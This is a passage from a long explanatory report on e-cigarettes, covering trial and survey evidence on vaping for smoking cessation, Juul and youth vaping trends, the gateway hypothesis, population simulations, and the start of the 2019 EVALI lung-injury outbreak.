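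The evidence supports that conclusion for smokers who switch completely, because their exposure to most of the measured toxicants falls, in some cases by more than 90%. It is not enough to put a precise percentage on lifetime harm, whether 95% or the withdrawn estimate of two-thirds. Wilson and colleagues want larger trials that randomly assign smokers to keep smoking, switch to vaping or give up both, and that house participants so researchers can be sure what they use. Such trials would improve the biomarker evidence within months, but measuring the effect on cancer rates requires following cohorts for decades.

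Policymakers may not need an exact figure. In the hopeful case of the net-benefit calculation, raising vaping's assumed harm from 5% to 10% of smoking's lowers the benefit only from +73 to +56. But at 33%, the withdrawn estimate, the benefit becomes a net loss of about 22.

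## Whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit

Smokers who start vaping probably gain little unless they stop smoking, because toxicant levels hardly fall in people who do both. In the net-benefit calculation, S is the number of smokers who quit because of e-cigarettes, and the evidence about it conflicts. In randomized trials, smokers given e-cigarettes quit more often than those given patches or gum, but in population surveys, smokers who vape have often been no more likely to quit than other smokers, and sometimes less likely.

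### Three trials

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. The groups then start out alike on average in motivation, addiction and everything else, so a later difference in quit rates probably comes from the treatment.

Hajek, Phillips-Waller and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*, recruited 886 smokers at English stop-smoking services. One group received nicotine replacement products of their choice, including combinations, for up to three months. The other received a refillable vape and a bottle of liquid, and then had to buy more liquid themselves. Both groups had weekly counselling for at least four weeks. Breath tests confirmed that 18.0% of the vape group and 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group had stopped smoking after a year. The relative risk (the first rate divided by the second) was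 1.83.

*Electronic Nicotine-Delivery Systems for Smoking Cessation* (Auer, Schoeni and colleagues, 2024) reports a Swiss trial in which 1,246 smokers received counselling. Of these, 622 also got free e-cigarettes and liquid, while the other 624 got a voucher they could spend on anything, including nicotine replacement. After six months, 28.9% of the e-cigarette group had continuously abstained from smoking, compared with 16.3% of the voucher group.

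*Electronic Cigarettes vs Varenicline for Smoking Cessation in Adults* (Tuisku, Rahkola and colleagues, 2024) compared vapes with the prescription drug varenicline in 458 Finnish daily smokers aged 25 to 35. Everyone received both a vape and tablets, so that nobody could easily tell who was getting which treatment. Six months after the start, 40.4% of those with nicotine in their vapes had not smoked in the past week, compared with 43.8% of those taking varenicline and 19.7% of those whose vapes and tablets were both inactive. The trial was too small to show whether nicotine vapes or varenicline worked better, and the Royal College of Physicians also found no clear difference between them in the wider evidence.

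### Four more quitters per hundred

Cochrane, a charity that reviews medical evidence, pools such trials and updates the result as new ones appear. Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* announced the latest update on 26 August 2026. The update covers 80 randomized trials and 29,861 people. The relative risks below come from CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* (2026), a summary by a cannabis-medicine practice. The numbers of quitters come from Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*.

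| Nicotine vapes compared with | Trials (people) | Relative risk | Quitters per 100 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine replacement therapy | 11 (4,114) | 1.61 | 8–10 against 6 | High |
| Vapes without nicotine | 7 (1,918) | 1.34 | 8–10 against 6 | Moderate |
| Counselling alone or no support | 11 (7,214) | 1.75 | 8–10 against 5 | Low |

Few smokers quit with nicotine replacement, so a relative risk of 1.61 means only a few extra quitters per 100. If 6 in 100 smokers quit with nicotine replacement, about 6 × 1.61 = 9.7 would quit with vapes, or nearly four more. About 27 smokers would have to use vapes instead of patches or gum to produce one extra quitter. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk, from 1.23 to 2.12, corresponds to a range of about one to seven extra quitters per 100.

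The figure of 6 is an assumption. Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues explained in the previous edition of *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025) that it is the quit rate they would expect from nicotine replacement with limited counselling. The English trial produced eight extra quitters per 100 partly because the quit rate in its comparison group was higher than this.

The reviewers call evidence "high certainty" when they are very confident that the true effect is close to their estimate. They gave the comparison with counselling or no support a low rating for two reasons. One group received more help than the other, and participants knew what they were getting, so someone who hoped for an e-cigarette and got nothing may not have tried very hard to quit.

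CED Clinic reports that the reviewers rated 12 of the 80 trials at low risk of bias and 41 at high risk. Of the 75 that reported their funding, 8 had support from the tobacco or vaping industry. Leaving out the industry-funded and high-risk trials did not change the conclusions. Six of the reviewers had worked on trials in the review, but they did not assess their own trials.

A better objection is that the trials compared vapes with varied forms of nicotine replacement, as Darush Attar-Zadeh, a respiratory pharmacist, points out in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026). The trials therefore don't show that vapes work better than the most effective form, a patch combined with a faster-acting product such as gum and backed by counselling. According to the Royal College of Physicians, the largest trial in pregnant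 women found vapes and nicotine replacement about equally effective.

A 2026 overview of 14 earlier reviews is also titled *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*. HealthDay's *Nicotine e-cigarettes most effective in helping smokers quit* (2026) reports that all 21 of the overview's comparisons favoured e-cigarettes, with relative risks or odds ratios of 1.17 to 1.67 against nicotine replacement. Many of the reviews drew on the same trials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

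### Quitting smoking and quitting nicotine

Many people who stop smoking with a vape keep vaping. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), a briefing from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, reports that 54% of people who use vapes to stop smoking, including those who fail to quit, still use them at six months. Of the 79 people in the English trial's vaping group who had quit smoking, 63 (80%) were still vaping after a year. Of the 44 who had quit in the nicotine replacement group, only 4 were still using nicotine replacement.

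| Per 100 people after a year | Vape group | Nicotine replacement group |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 82.0 | 90.1 |
| Not smoking, still using the assigned product | 14.4 | 0.9 |
| Not smoking, no longer using the assigned product | 3.7 | 9.0 |

Whether e-cigarettes succeeded depends on whether success means quitting smoking or quitting nicotine as well. They nearly doubled the number of people who stopped smoking, but fewer than half as many people in the e-cigarette group as in the comparison group had given up both cigarettes and their substitute. The Swiss trial also favored e-cigarettes for quitting smoking but not for quitting nicotine. Six months after the start, only 20.1% of its e-cigarette group had gone a week without any nicotine, compared with 33.7% of the comparison group.

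The harm-reduction camp holds that a smoker who switches completely to vaping has escaped most of the danger. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the senior author of the Cochrane review, describes the switch as a transition, and her team is now reviewing ways to help people stop vaping. The precautionary camp objects that the person is still addicted, faces an unknown long-term risk, and remains a customer of the seller. Some people, such as Andrew McCracken of the charity Asthma + Lung UK, hold a position in between. He told The Pharmaceutical Journal that vapes help people quit smoking, but that those people also need help to give up vaping eventually.

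The English figures can be used to test how much this objection matters, assuming that the results last, nicotine replacement is harmless and everyone who failed to quit smokes as much as before. For every 100 people, the vape group then has about 8 fewer smokers than the nicotine replacement group, but 14 people who vape. The vape group is healthier overall unless vaping is more than about 57% as harmful as smoking.

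The vape group also has about 5 more people per 100 who remain addicted. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, each case of addiction would have to be worse than a lifetime of smoking to cancel the benefit. If vaping does a third of the harm, the figure in the withdrawn estimate, each case would have to be about 60% as bad as a lifetime of smoking. Continued addiction is therefore a real drawback, but a weak reason to refuse a vape to an adult who already smokes.

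These numbers also give a rough experimental estimate of D, the people who would have quit nicotine altogether but vape instead. On net, there were about 5 of them for every 8 people who would otherwise have kept smoking. The ratio is probably lower outside a clinic, because fewer smokers quit without medicine and counselling.

One year is too short to show how former smokers who vape fare later. Vaping might protect them from relapse by satisfying their craving, or it might prolong the craving. The Royal College of Physicians found little evidence on how vaping affects relapse.

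### Surveys of smokers who vape

Sara Kalkhoran and Stanton Glantz published the best-known result on the other side in 2016, in *E-cigarettes and smoking cessation in real-world and clinical settings*. They reviewed 38 studies and pooled the 20 that had a comparison group. Smokers who vaped had 28% lower odds of quitting than those who did not, an odds ratio of 0.72. (The odds are the number who quit divided by the number who don't.)

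Five years later, *E-Cigarette Use and Adult Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Wang, Bhadriraju and Glantz, 2021) analysed trials and observational studies separately. Across nine trials, smokers who received vapes were about 1.55 times as likely to quit. Across the observational studies, in which people chose whether to vape, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.95, too close to 1 to show an effect in either direction. Glantz therefore accepts that trials favour vapes, but disputes what they imply for vapes that people buy and use as they like.

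Observational studies cover far more people than trials do, and in ordinary life, but smokers who choose to vape differ from those who don't. For example, people may turn to vapes because quitting is especially hard for them, a problem called confounding by indication. Suppose that 20% of 500 lightly addicted smokers would quit without help, but only 5% of 500 heavily addicted ones would. If vaping made everyone 50% more likely to quit, but the heavily addicted were much more likely to try it, vapers could still quit at a lower rate than non-vapers.

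| | Vape | Don't vape |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly addicted | 30 of 100 quit (30%) | 80 of 400 quit (20%) |
| Heavily addicted | 30 of 400 quit (7.5%) | 5 of 100 quit (5%) |
| Everyone | 60 of 500 quit (12%) | 85 of 500 quit (17%) |

Vapes help both kinds of smoker, but a survey that ignored addiction would find vapers less successful at quitting, with an odds ratio of about 0.67, even lower than Kalkhoran and Glantz's. Researchers usually adjust for cigarettes smoked per day and similar measures, but these capture addiction imperfectly, and it is easy to miss a history of failed attempts to quit.

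The second problem is the timing of recruitment. Many studies recruit current smokers, ask whether they vape, and check a year later who has quit smoking. This leaves out anyone who took up vaping and quit smoking before the first interview.

Suppose 1,000 smokers take up vaping. In the first year 200 of them quit smoking, and in the second, 40 of the remaining 800 do. Another 1,000 smokers never vape, and 7% of those still smoking quit each year, which makes 70 and then 65. Over two years vaping looks like a success, with 240 quitters against 135. But a study that begins after the first year misses the people for whom vaping worked best, because they have already quit, and it finds that 5% of the vapers quit, compared with 7% of the others.

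Other biases make vapes look more effective, because smokers who buy them may be keener to quit. Wang and colleagues also looked separately at smokers who wanted to quit and still found no clear benefit. This is evidence against the idea that the surveys' results are negative only because many of the vapers in them don't want to stop smoking.

In the same analysis, daily vapers had about 1.5 times the odds of quitting of people who did not vape, while less frequent vapers had about half the odds of non-vapers. In *Why is the Royal College of Physicians concluding the ecigs help smokers*, Glantz criticized the College's 2024 report for using the result for daily users to recommend regular vaping but ignoring the same analysis when it judged whether vapes work. He has a point about consistency. The daily-use result is also weak support for the College's advice, because smokers who switch successfully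 will naturally vape every day, while those who dislike vaping will do it rarely and keep smoking.

### Opposite answers from one survey

The Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH) study interviews the same Americans repeatedly, which should make it easier to tell whether smokers started vaping before they quit. But researchers using its data have reached opposite conclusions about whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit.

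*Predictors of cigarette discontinuation and reduction among adults never planning to quit* reports that about 17% of American adult smokers smoke daily and never plan to quit, and that most population research on vaping concentrates on people already planning or trying to quit. Kasza, Edwards and colleagues (2021) followed PATH participants who initially smoked daily, did not vape and never planned to quit. Of those who were vaping daily at the next interview, 28.0% had stopped smoking, compared with 5.8% of those who were not vaping. If vaping caused part of this difference, it helped people who would not have gone to a stop-smoking clinic. But the researchers recorded vaping and quitting at the same interview, so someone who had tried vaping, failed to quit smoking and then stopped vaping counted as a non-vaper.

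*Effectiveness of e-cigarettes as aids for smoking cessation* (Chen, Pierce and colleagues, 2022) examined PATH smokers who had recently tried to quit. Among those who used e-cigarettes in the attempt, 9.9% later went at least a year without cigarettes, compared with 18.6% of those who used no product. One would expect this gap if the smokers who find quitting hardest are the ones who seek help. But e-cigarette users also had less success than people who used medicines, who had sought help too. The researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but it is hard to know whether they adjusted enough.

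Even within one survey, the result can reverse depending on whom researchers include and when they ask about vaping. The pooled odds ratios are therefore hard to trust in either direction, because combining studies with the same bias makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

### Vapes from a shop

Glantz's main reply to the trials, which doesn't depend on those odds ratios, is that they test a supervised treatment, while adults can buy vapes and use them however they want. A smoker in a trial has agreed to quit, has a counsellor and often gets free supplies. Someone who buys a vape at a petrol station may only want nicotine where smoking is forbidden.

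Both groups in the English trial received counselling, so counselling by itself cannot explain the difference between them. Free supplies cannot explain it either, since the vape group had to buy its own liquid after the first bottle. But counselling might make vapes work better than they would alone, for example by teaching people to use them often enough. Testing this would require trials with less support.

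One such trial, reported in *Cessation of Smoking Trial in the Emergency Department* (Pope, Clark and colleagues, 2024), recruited smokers who had come to British emergency departments for other reasons. One group received brief advice, a vape starter kit and a referral to a stop-smoking service, while the other received written information about such services. After six months, 7.2% of the first group had stopped smoking, compared with 4.1% of the second. The benefit therefore persisted with much less support, though the absolute gain was only about three people per 100, and the advice and referral may have produced some of that gain.

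Results for homeless smokers are less encouraging than the College's account suggested. *Feasibility and acceptability of strategies aiming to increase smoking cessation rates*, a review of programmes to help them quit, found mixed results from free starter kits. In one small British study, 6.3% of those who received vapes had stayed off cigarettes at 24 weeks, compared with nobody in the other group.

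Products on sale also change faster than trials can test them. Cochrane wants more evidence on newer devices, which deliver nicotine better and so might help more people quit. But *Public health impact of disposable electronic cigarettes since 2021*, a research review, cites four follow-up surveys suggesting that disposables replaced some cigarettes in the short term without improving long-term quitting. Those surveys have the same weaknesses as the other surveys. Whether flavours matter for quitting is a separate dispute.

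### Trends in England

Researchers can also study vaping in ordinary life by following a whole country, which avoids comparing smokers who chose to vape with those who did not. Beard, West and colleagues (2016, *BMJ*) did this using regular surveys of English smokers from 2006 to 2015. As vaping became more common among smokers, a larger share of attempts to quit succeeded, but smokers did not make more attempts. The Royal College of Physicians drew on work of this kind for its estimate of 30,000 to 50,000 extra quitters a year.

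That estimate is about the right size if the trials are correct. Suppose England has 5.5 million smokers, 40% of them try to quit each year, and a third of those use a vape. If vapes produce four extra quitters per 100 attempts, that makes about 29,000 extra quitters a year. An effect of this size would be easy to miss in national smoking rates. The agreement between the two numbers doesn't prove that vapes caused the rise in successful attempts, because other influences on quitting changed over the same years.

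Glantz reads the English trends differently. Because vaping has grown faster than smoking has declined, he infers that dual use must be increasing and concludes that promoting vapes is increasing harm in England. But the totals alone do not show that dual use is increasing. Vaping can also grow because former smokers keep vaping for years after they quit, or because people who never smoked take it up, and neither adds to dual use. Researchers have to follow individuals to tell these causes apart.

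### Evidence that would settle it

The trials are good evidence that giving vapes to adults who want to quit smoking makes them more likely to succeed. The surveys do not refute this, because the groups of smokers they compare probably differed to begin with. But the trials cannot show what happens when millions of people buy vapes without advice, including many who are not trying to quit. Population trends include all of those people, but can't separate the effect of vapes from the effects of everything else that changed.

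A more decisive experiment would randomize access to e-cigarettes instead of treatment. Researchers could recruit smokers whether or not they wanted to quit, then give half of them, chosen at random, vouchers for ordinary vape shops without any counselling. The rest would get vouchers of equal value for something else. For several years, the researchers would record who smoked, vaped or did both, and they would analyze everyone in their original group, including people who never used the voucher. A government could run a larger version by offering free vapes in some randomly chosen districts before others.

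If the vape group smoked no less after three years, Glantz would be right that the clinical result does not carry over to consumer products, at least where the trial took place. If it smoked less, the null results from surveys would seem to reflect which smokers choose to vape. Even then, the harm-reduction camp would have to show that most of those who switched stay off cigarettes.

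## Youth vaping and the gateway question

Much of the American argument over e-cigarettes was about people who did not smoke, whom the studies of quitting do not cover. It grew fierce because of one product, Juul, which spread through high schools in 2017 and 2018.

### Juul

Pax Labs launched Juul, a pod device, in 2015 and made it a separate company in 2017. Earlier liquids used freebase nicotine, which is alkaline and stings the throat. Juul used nicotine salts, made with benzoic acid, which evaporate less readily from the droplets and so irritate the throat less. Users could comfortably inhale a much stronger liquid, and the nicotine reached the blood nearly as fast as from a cigarette. Smokers are used to harshness, but it is one of the few things that discourage young teenagers from taking a second puff.

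The company first advertised Juul with bright colours and fashionable young models, gave it away at launch parties and promoted it on social media. It sold pods in flavours such as mango and crème brûlée. The device looked like a USB stick and left little smell, so pupils could use it in class. Juul Labs has always said that it wanted adult smokers as customers, and it probably did. But after a two-year investigation, the attorneys general of more than thirty states concluded that its marketing had appealed to under-age users and that its checks on buyers' ages were weak.

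In December 2018, the month the Surgeon General declared youth vaping an epidemic, Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul. A company that Judge Kessler had found liable for fraud over light cigarettes now owned about a third of the company that made the vape most popular with American teenagers. This was close to what the precautionary camp had predicted. By the end of 2022 Altria valued its stake at $250 million, and it gave up the stake the following March.

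Juul agreed in September 2022 to pay $438.5 million to the states that had investigated it. That December it settled more than 5,000 lawsuits by families, school districts and local governments, and in April 2023 it agreed to pay $462 million to six more states and the District of Columbia. It accepted limits on its marketing but admitted no wrongdoing. The FDA ordered Juul's products off the market in 2022 but authorized them in 2025.

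### The school surveys

American teenagers were vaping before Juul took off. *Association Between Initial Use of e-Cigarettes and Subsequent Cigarette Smoking Among Adolescents* (Soneji, Barrington-Trimis and colleagues, 2017) reports that the share of high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 16.0% in 2015, when it passed the share who had smoked (9.3%). Vaping then fell before rising again. The percentages below are of all high school students and come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the CDC and the FDA run in American schools.

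| Year | Vaped in past month | Vaped on 20 or more days (approx.) | Smoked in past month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 20.8 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 2019 | 27.5 | 9 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 2021 | 11.3 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 14.1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3 | 1.7 |

The pandemic cut the 2020 survey short and moved the 2021 survey online, with many pupils answering at home, and these changes may explain part of the drop between those years. By 2024 vaping was well below its 2017 level, but pupils who vaped did so more often. About two-fifths of them had vaped on at least 20 of the past 30 days, up from about a fifth in 2017. They had also mostly abandoned Juul, and the brand they named most often was Elf Bar, a disposable. By 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, both vaping and smoking were significantly lower than in 2022.

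British teenagers took up vaping later. In the official survey of English pupils aged 11 to 15, 6% were vaping in 2018 and 9% in both 2021 and 2023, while smoking fell from 5% to 3% and stayed there. ASH, which surveys 11- to 17-year-olds across Great Britain, found that vaping rose from 3.3% in 2021 to 7.6% in 2023, then slipped to 7.2% in 2024. *Interventions delivered in healthcare settings to promote vaping cessation in children* (Shen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) also describes British rates as having stabilized.

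Smoking fell in both countries while vaping spread. Vaping may have had little to do with the decline, or it may have drawn teenagers away from cigarettes. It may also have led some people to start smoking while other influences, such as taxes and smoking bans, reduced smoking by more.

### From vaping to smoking

Supporters of the gateway hypothesis usually argue that a teenager addicted to nicotine may look for a stronger or cheaper source. Soneji and colleagues add that vaping gives teenagers practice in the motions of smoking, such as the hand movements, inhaling and blowing rings.

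To test the gateway hypothesis, researchers usually recruit teenagers who have never smoked, record who has vaped, and ask some months later who has smoked. Soneji and colleagues pooled seven such studies, with 8,168 participants. Of those who had tried vaping at the start, 23.2% went on to smoke, compared with 7.2% of the others. Adjusted for factors such as age, sex, parents' education, rebelliousness and friends' smoking, the odds ratio was 3.50 (95% confidence interval 2.38 to 5.16). Two further studies of smoking in the past month gave an odds ratio of 4.28, but only 119 of their participants were vaping at the start.

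Khouja, Suddell and colleagues (2020), in *Is e-cigarette use in non-smoking young adults associated with later smoking?*, extended the analysis to 17 studies. The odds ratio was 4.59 before adjustment and 2.92 after (2.30 to 3.71). The studies' results varied widely, as did the number of characteristics they adjusted for, which ranged from four to more than twenty. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between e-cigarette use* (2024) reported a pooled estimate of 3.7 and listed six earlier estimates, all between 2.9 and 4.1.

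*Vaping and harm in young people* (Golder, Hartwell and colleagues, 2025) is a review of reviews, so it is a further step removed from the primary studies. All 21 of the reviews on starting to smoke found an association with vaping, with odds ratios from 1.50 to 26.01 and most around 3. Golder and colleagues consider this consistent with a causal effect, though they accept that nobody has established one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the reviews cited only 90 separate primary studies a total of 323 times, and Golder and colleagues rated 13 of the reviews critically low in quality.

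Most of these studies count trying a cigarette even once as smoking. The gap between 23.2% and 7.2% is 16 percentage points, about the share assumed in the pessimistic case of the net-benefit calculation, but that case concerned people who became lifelong smokers. Evidence on regular smoking is more limited. *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes two analyses of the American PATH study. In one, having vaped raised the risk of later daily smoking by 7 percentage points. In the other, current vaping raised the risk of starting and continuing to smoke by about 2 points, but the margin of error included zero.

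### Teenagers who might have smoked anyway

The main rival explanation is a common liability. The same temperament, genes, friends and family troubles may lead a teenager to try both vaping and smoking, usually vaping first because vapes are easier to get or taste better. If so, teenagers who vape would be more likely to smoke than other teenagers even if vaping didn't lead anyone to smoke.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 teenagers who have never smoked are risk-takers. Of these 200, 60% try vaping, and 40% would go on to smoke even without vaping. For the other 800, the figures are 10% and 5%.

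| | Vapers who smoke later | Non-vapers who smoke later | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping has no effect | 52 of 200 (26%) | 68 of 800 (8.5%) | 3.8 |
| Vaping halves each vaper's risk | 26 of 200 (13%) | 68 of 800 (8.5%) | 1.6 |

The first row has no gateway effect, yet its odds ratio is almost the same as the unadjusted figure in Soneji and colleagues' data (3.83). In the second row, vaping prevents 26 teenagers from smoking, but vapers are still more likely to smoke than non-vapers because so many of them were risk-takers to begin with. This is a counterexample to Golder and colleagues' argument that if vaping diverted young people from cigarettes, vapers would be less likely to smoke than non-vapers.

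Adjustment is meant to solve this by comparing risk-takers only with other risk-takers. But researchers have to identify them from questionnaires, which are poor at measuring traits such as impulsivity. In the first row's example, where vaping has no effect, a questionnaire that classifies 80% of each group correctly would lower the odds ratio only from 3.8 to about 2.8 after adjustment. Khouja and colleagues' estimate fell by a similar amount. A real gateway effect could produce the same ratio, so the similarity doesn't rule one out. But an odds ratio of about 3 after adjustment is weak evidence against a common liability.

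More thorough adjustment has produced mixed results. Begh and colleagues report that when Sun and colleagues adjusted PATH data for more and more characteristics, the odds ratio for the latest pair of interviews fell from 4.07 to 1.35, which is not reliably different from 1. Cheng and colleagues, also using PATH, found no association between vaping and smoking once their model accounted for a general tendency to use tobacco. But in a British study that had followed its participants since infancy, adjustment barely changed the result, from 5.31 to 5.25.

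Adjustment can also make vaping's effect look too small. Sun and colleagues' last model controlled for how open teenagers were to smoking. If vaping had already made some of them more willing to try a cigarette, controlling for that willingness would hide part of vaping's effect on smoking.

Some better evidence for the gateway hypothesis comes from studies that divided teenagers by their susceptibility to smoking. Seven of nine found a stronger link between vaping and smoking among those who seemed least likely to smoke. Vaping could be what leads these teenagers to smoke. But teenagers who say they will never smoke, and then vape, may be more adventurous than their answers suggest. Odds ratios also tend to look large in groups where few people smoke to begin with.

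Khouja and colleagues propose using a negative control, an outcome that vaping could hardly cause but that a taste for risk would, such as the number of sexual partners. None of their 17 studies had one. Golder and colleagues' figures for alcohol may be the closest substitute. Young people who vaped had 4.5 to 6.7 times the odds of drinking, a stronger association than most reviews found for smoking. Golder and colleagues lean towards a gateway explanation for drinking too. It seems more likely that teenagers inclined to vape are also inclined to drink, though nicotine might have some effect on drinking, so alcohol is not a clean negative control.

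Shahab, Beard and Brown (2020), in *Association of initial e-cigarette and other tobacco product use*, used the American school survey to compare vaping with other ways of starting. Teenagers whose first product was an e-cigarette were less likely to have smoked cigarettes than those who had begun with cigars, smokeless tobacco or other non-cigarette products, so vaping doesn't appear to be an unusually strong route to smoking. The comparison cannot show whether the teenagers who vaped first would have smoked less if they had tried none of these products.

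Khouja and colleagues found only one study that looked separately at vaping with and without nicotine. Both predicted smoking, with an odds ratio of 11.90 for vapes with nicotine and 5.36 for vapes without. This suggests that nicotine addiction may not fully explain the link, although some participants had used both kinds and were counted in both groups.

Some of the association may come from teenagers who had already smoked but denied it at the first interview and admitted it at the second, and so were counted as new smokers. *Do electronic cigarettes increase cigarette smoking in UK adolescents?* used breath tests at 20 English schools to reduce this problem and still found an adjusted odds ratio of 4.06. But carbon monoxide leaves the breath within hours, so the tests could not detect a pupil who had last smoked a month earlier.

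### Smoking rates across whole populations

Even if vaping leads some teenagers to smoke, it could still reduce youth smoking overall by keeping a larger number off cigarettes. Studies that follow individuals are poorly suited to detecting this net effect, but population studies can measure it. Economists have compared American states that taxed e-cigarettes or banned their sale to minors with states that had not yet done so. If vaping leads to smoking on balance, such policies should reduce youth smoking.

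Restrictions on e-cigarettes mostly seem to have increased youth smoking. One analysis found that an extra dollar of e-cigarette tax raised smoking among school students by 1.3 percentage points, and another found that banning e-cigarette sales to minors raised tobacco smoking among 12- to 17-year-olds by 0.9 points. Begh and colleagues compared 21 studies of e-cigarette availability. Twelve found significantly less youth smoking where vapes were easier to get or more common, and two, which were among the weakest in design, found significantly more. The typical effect was one or two percentage points.

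Begh and colleagues nevertheless rated the certainty of this evidence as "very low", the lowest grade. Fourteen of the studies used the same surveys as others in the set, and most came from the United States. Michael Pesko, who co-wrote the review, had also written or co-written several of the 12 favourable studies, though he took no part in selecting or appraising them. The cohort studies were weaker still, with every large one at serious or critical risk of bias. Khouja and colleagues had rated most of the studies in their own review as good, but on a more lenient scale.

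Trends over time are harder to read than comparisons between states. By one account in the review, the decline in American youth smoking became two to four times as fast after vaping took off around 2014. The precautionary camp's reply is that smoking might have fallen faster still without vapes, and there is some evidence for that too. Harrell and colleagues found that youth smoking fell by 0.75 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2013 and by 1.64 points in the following year, but by only 0.37 points a year from 2015 to 2019. Begh and colleagues count this among the 12 favourable results, presumably because of the sudden drop in 2014. A critic could just as well cite the slower decline afterwards. (Part of the slowing is arithmetic, because when fewer teenagers smoke, the same proportional fall amounts to fewer percentage points.)

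Smoking among American high school students kept falling after 2019, from 5.8% to 1.7%, even as vaping collapsed. It should have risen if vaping had been keeping large numbers of teenagers off cigarettes. The gateway hypothesis fits that decline but is harder to reconcile with 2011 to 2015, when smoking fell while vaping grew tenfold. Other influences have probably affected youth smoking more than vaping has. The policy studies are the best guide to vaping's own effect, and they suggest a modest diversion from cigarettes and no large gateway effect.

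### Two simulations with opposite signs

In 2018 two research groups published forecasts of how vaping would affect American health. Writing in *Tobacco Control*, David Levy and colleagues estimated the effects by 2100 if vaping largely replaced smoking within ten years. *Estimating the reduction in US mortality if cigarettes were largely replaced* reports that in their optimistic scenario the switch prevents 6.6 million premature deaths and saves 86.7 million years of life. The pessimistic scenario assumes that vaping is more harmful and has less favourable effects on starting and quitting smoking, but the switch still prevents 1.6 million premature deaths and saves 20.8 million years of life. Abrams has cited the optimistic estimate.

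In *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* (*PLOS One*), Soneji and colleagues estimated that vaping in 2014 would lead 2,070 additional people to quit smoking long-term and 168,000 additional young people to start smoking and be daily smokers in their late thirties. They estimated that the overall result would be a loss of 1.51 million years of life.

Soneji and colleagues found a large loss even though they assumed vaping was 95% less harmful than smoking. The two groups got opposite answers because of two other assumptions.

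The more important question is how many adults stop smoking. Levy and colleagues assumed that most smokers would leave cigarettes, which would move tens of millions of people out of danger, a benefit that no plausible number of new teenage smokers could cancel. Soneji and colleagues found almost no effect on quitting, with a margin of error from 42,900 fewer quitters to 46,200 more. The other question is whether youth vaping causes smoking. Soneji and colleagues assumed it does, and so estimated about 81 new smokers for every extra quitter. If a common liability explains most of the link between the two, most of the 168,000 new smokers in their estimate would have smoked anyway and should not be counted.

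A rough calculation shows how sensitive the negative result is to the number of smokers who quit. The loss is about nine years of life for each new smoker. If each lasting quitter gained five years, about 300,000 more quitters would offset the total loss. That is fewer than one in a hundred American smokers at the time. At the trials' rate of four extra quitters per hundred, 7.5 million smokers would have to try quitting with vapes, assuming no later relapse, which is a large number but not implausible over a few years.

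Soneji and colleagues also studied only one year, when devices were worse at delivering nicotine. Levy, Sánchez-Romero and colleagues (2021) took a more promising approach in *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*. They checked their model against the years before vaping was common, used it to project how smoking would have declined without vapes, and compared the projection with what happened. The model accounts for tobacco control policies, but any other cause of falling smoking it omits will look like a benefit of vaping.

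### Dependence without smoking

Settling whether vaping leads young people to smoke would not end the argument about youth vaping. In 2019 about 9% of American high school students vaped on at least 20 days a month, a larger share than had smoked at all in a given month in 2017. Many of these frequent vapers would probably never have used nicotine otherwise.

Golder and colleagues call addiction a serious and common harm of vaping, but note that none of the reviews they examined measured it, perhaps because everyone takes it for granted. They describe withdrawal and craving that disrupt daily life and affect how children behave at school. Because causation is unproven, they recommend restricting sales and marketing to the young as a precaution. Supporters of harm reduction can reply that restrictions are not obviously the cautious choice if some of them push teenagers towards cigarettes,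 as the policy studies suggest.

The strength of this reply depends on how bad one thinks nicotine dependence is in itself. In a hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils, vaping keeps 15 from becoming lifelong smokers by turning them into vapers, and makes 90 others dependent on nicotine who would never have used it. If vaping does 5% of the harm of smoking, the school is healthier overall. But the benefit disappears if addiction itself, in each of those 90 pupils, counts as about 11% of the harm of a lifetime's smoking. For the adults in the English quitting trial, each extra case of addiction would have had to be worse than a lifetime of smoking to cancel the benefit. It is therefore consistent to be alarmed by addiction in schools but not in adults who switch.

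In the example, every addiction is permanent, which is too pessimistic. Someone who vapes daily at sixteen and stops at twenty has lost much less than someone who is still vaping at fifty, and nobody yet knows how common each outcome will be. School surveys cannot show this, because researchers question different pupils each time and do not follow them after they leave school.

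## The 2019 lung injury outbreak and public beliefs about vaping

In the summer of 2019, after the Surgeon General had declared youth vaping an epidemic, young Americans who vaped began arriving at hospitals with severe lung injuries. Investigators eventually traced most of the cases to an additive in illicit cannabis cartridges, but by then the news had frightened people about vaping in general, even in countries with hardly any cases. Most British smokers now believe that vaping is at least as harmful as smoking.

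### From the first clusters to the final count

The outbreak began in March 2019, and doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois reported clusters of cases in July. The CDC started collecting reports from the states in August. In early September it advised people to consider not using any e-cigarettes while it investigated. Emergency visits peaked that month. In October the agency named the illness EVALI, for "e-cigarette, or vaping, product use-associated lung injury". By then there were 1,299 known cases in 49 states, according to Scientific American's *Vaping-Related Illness Has a New Name*.

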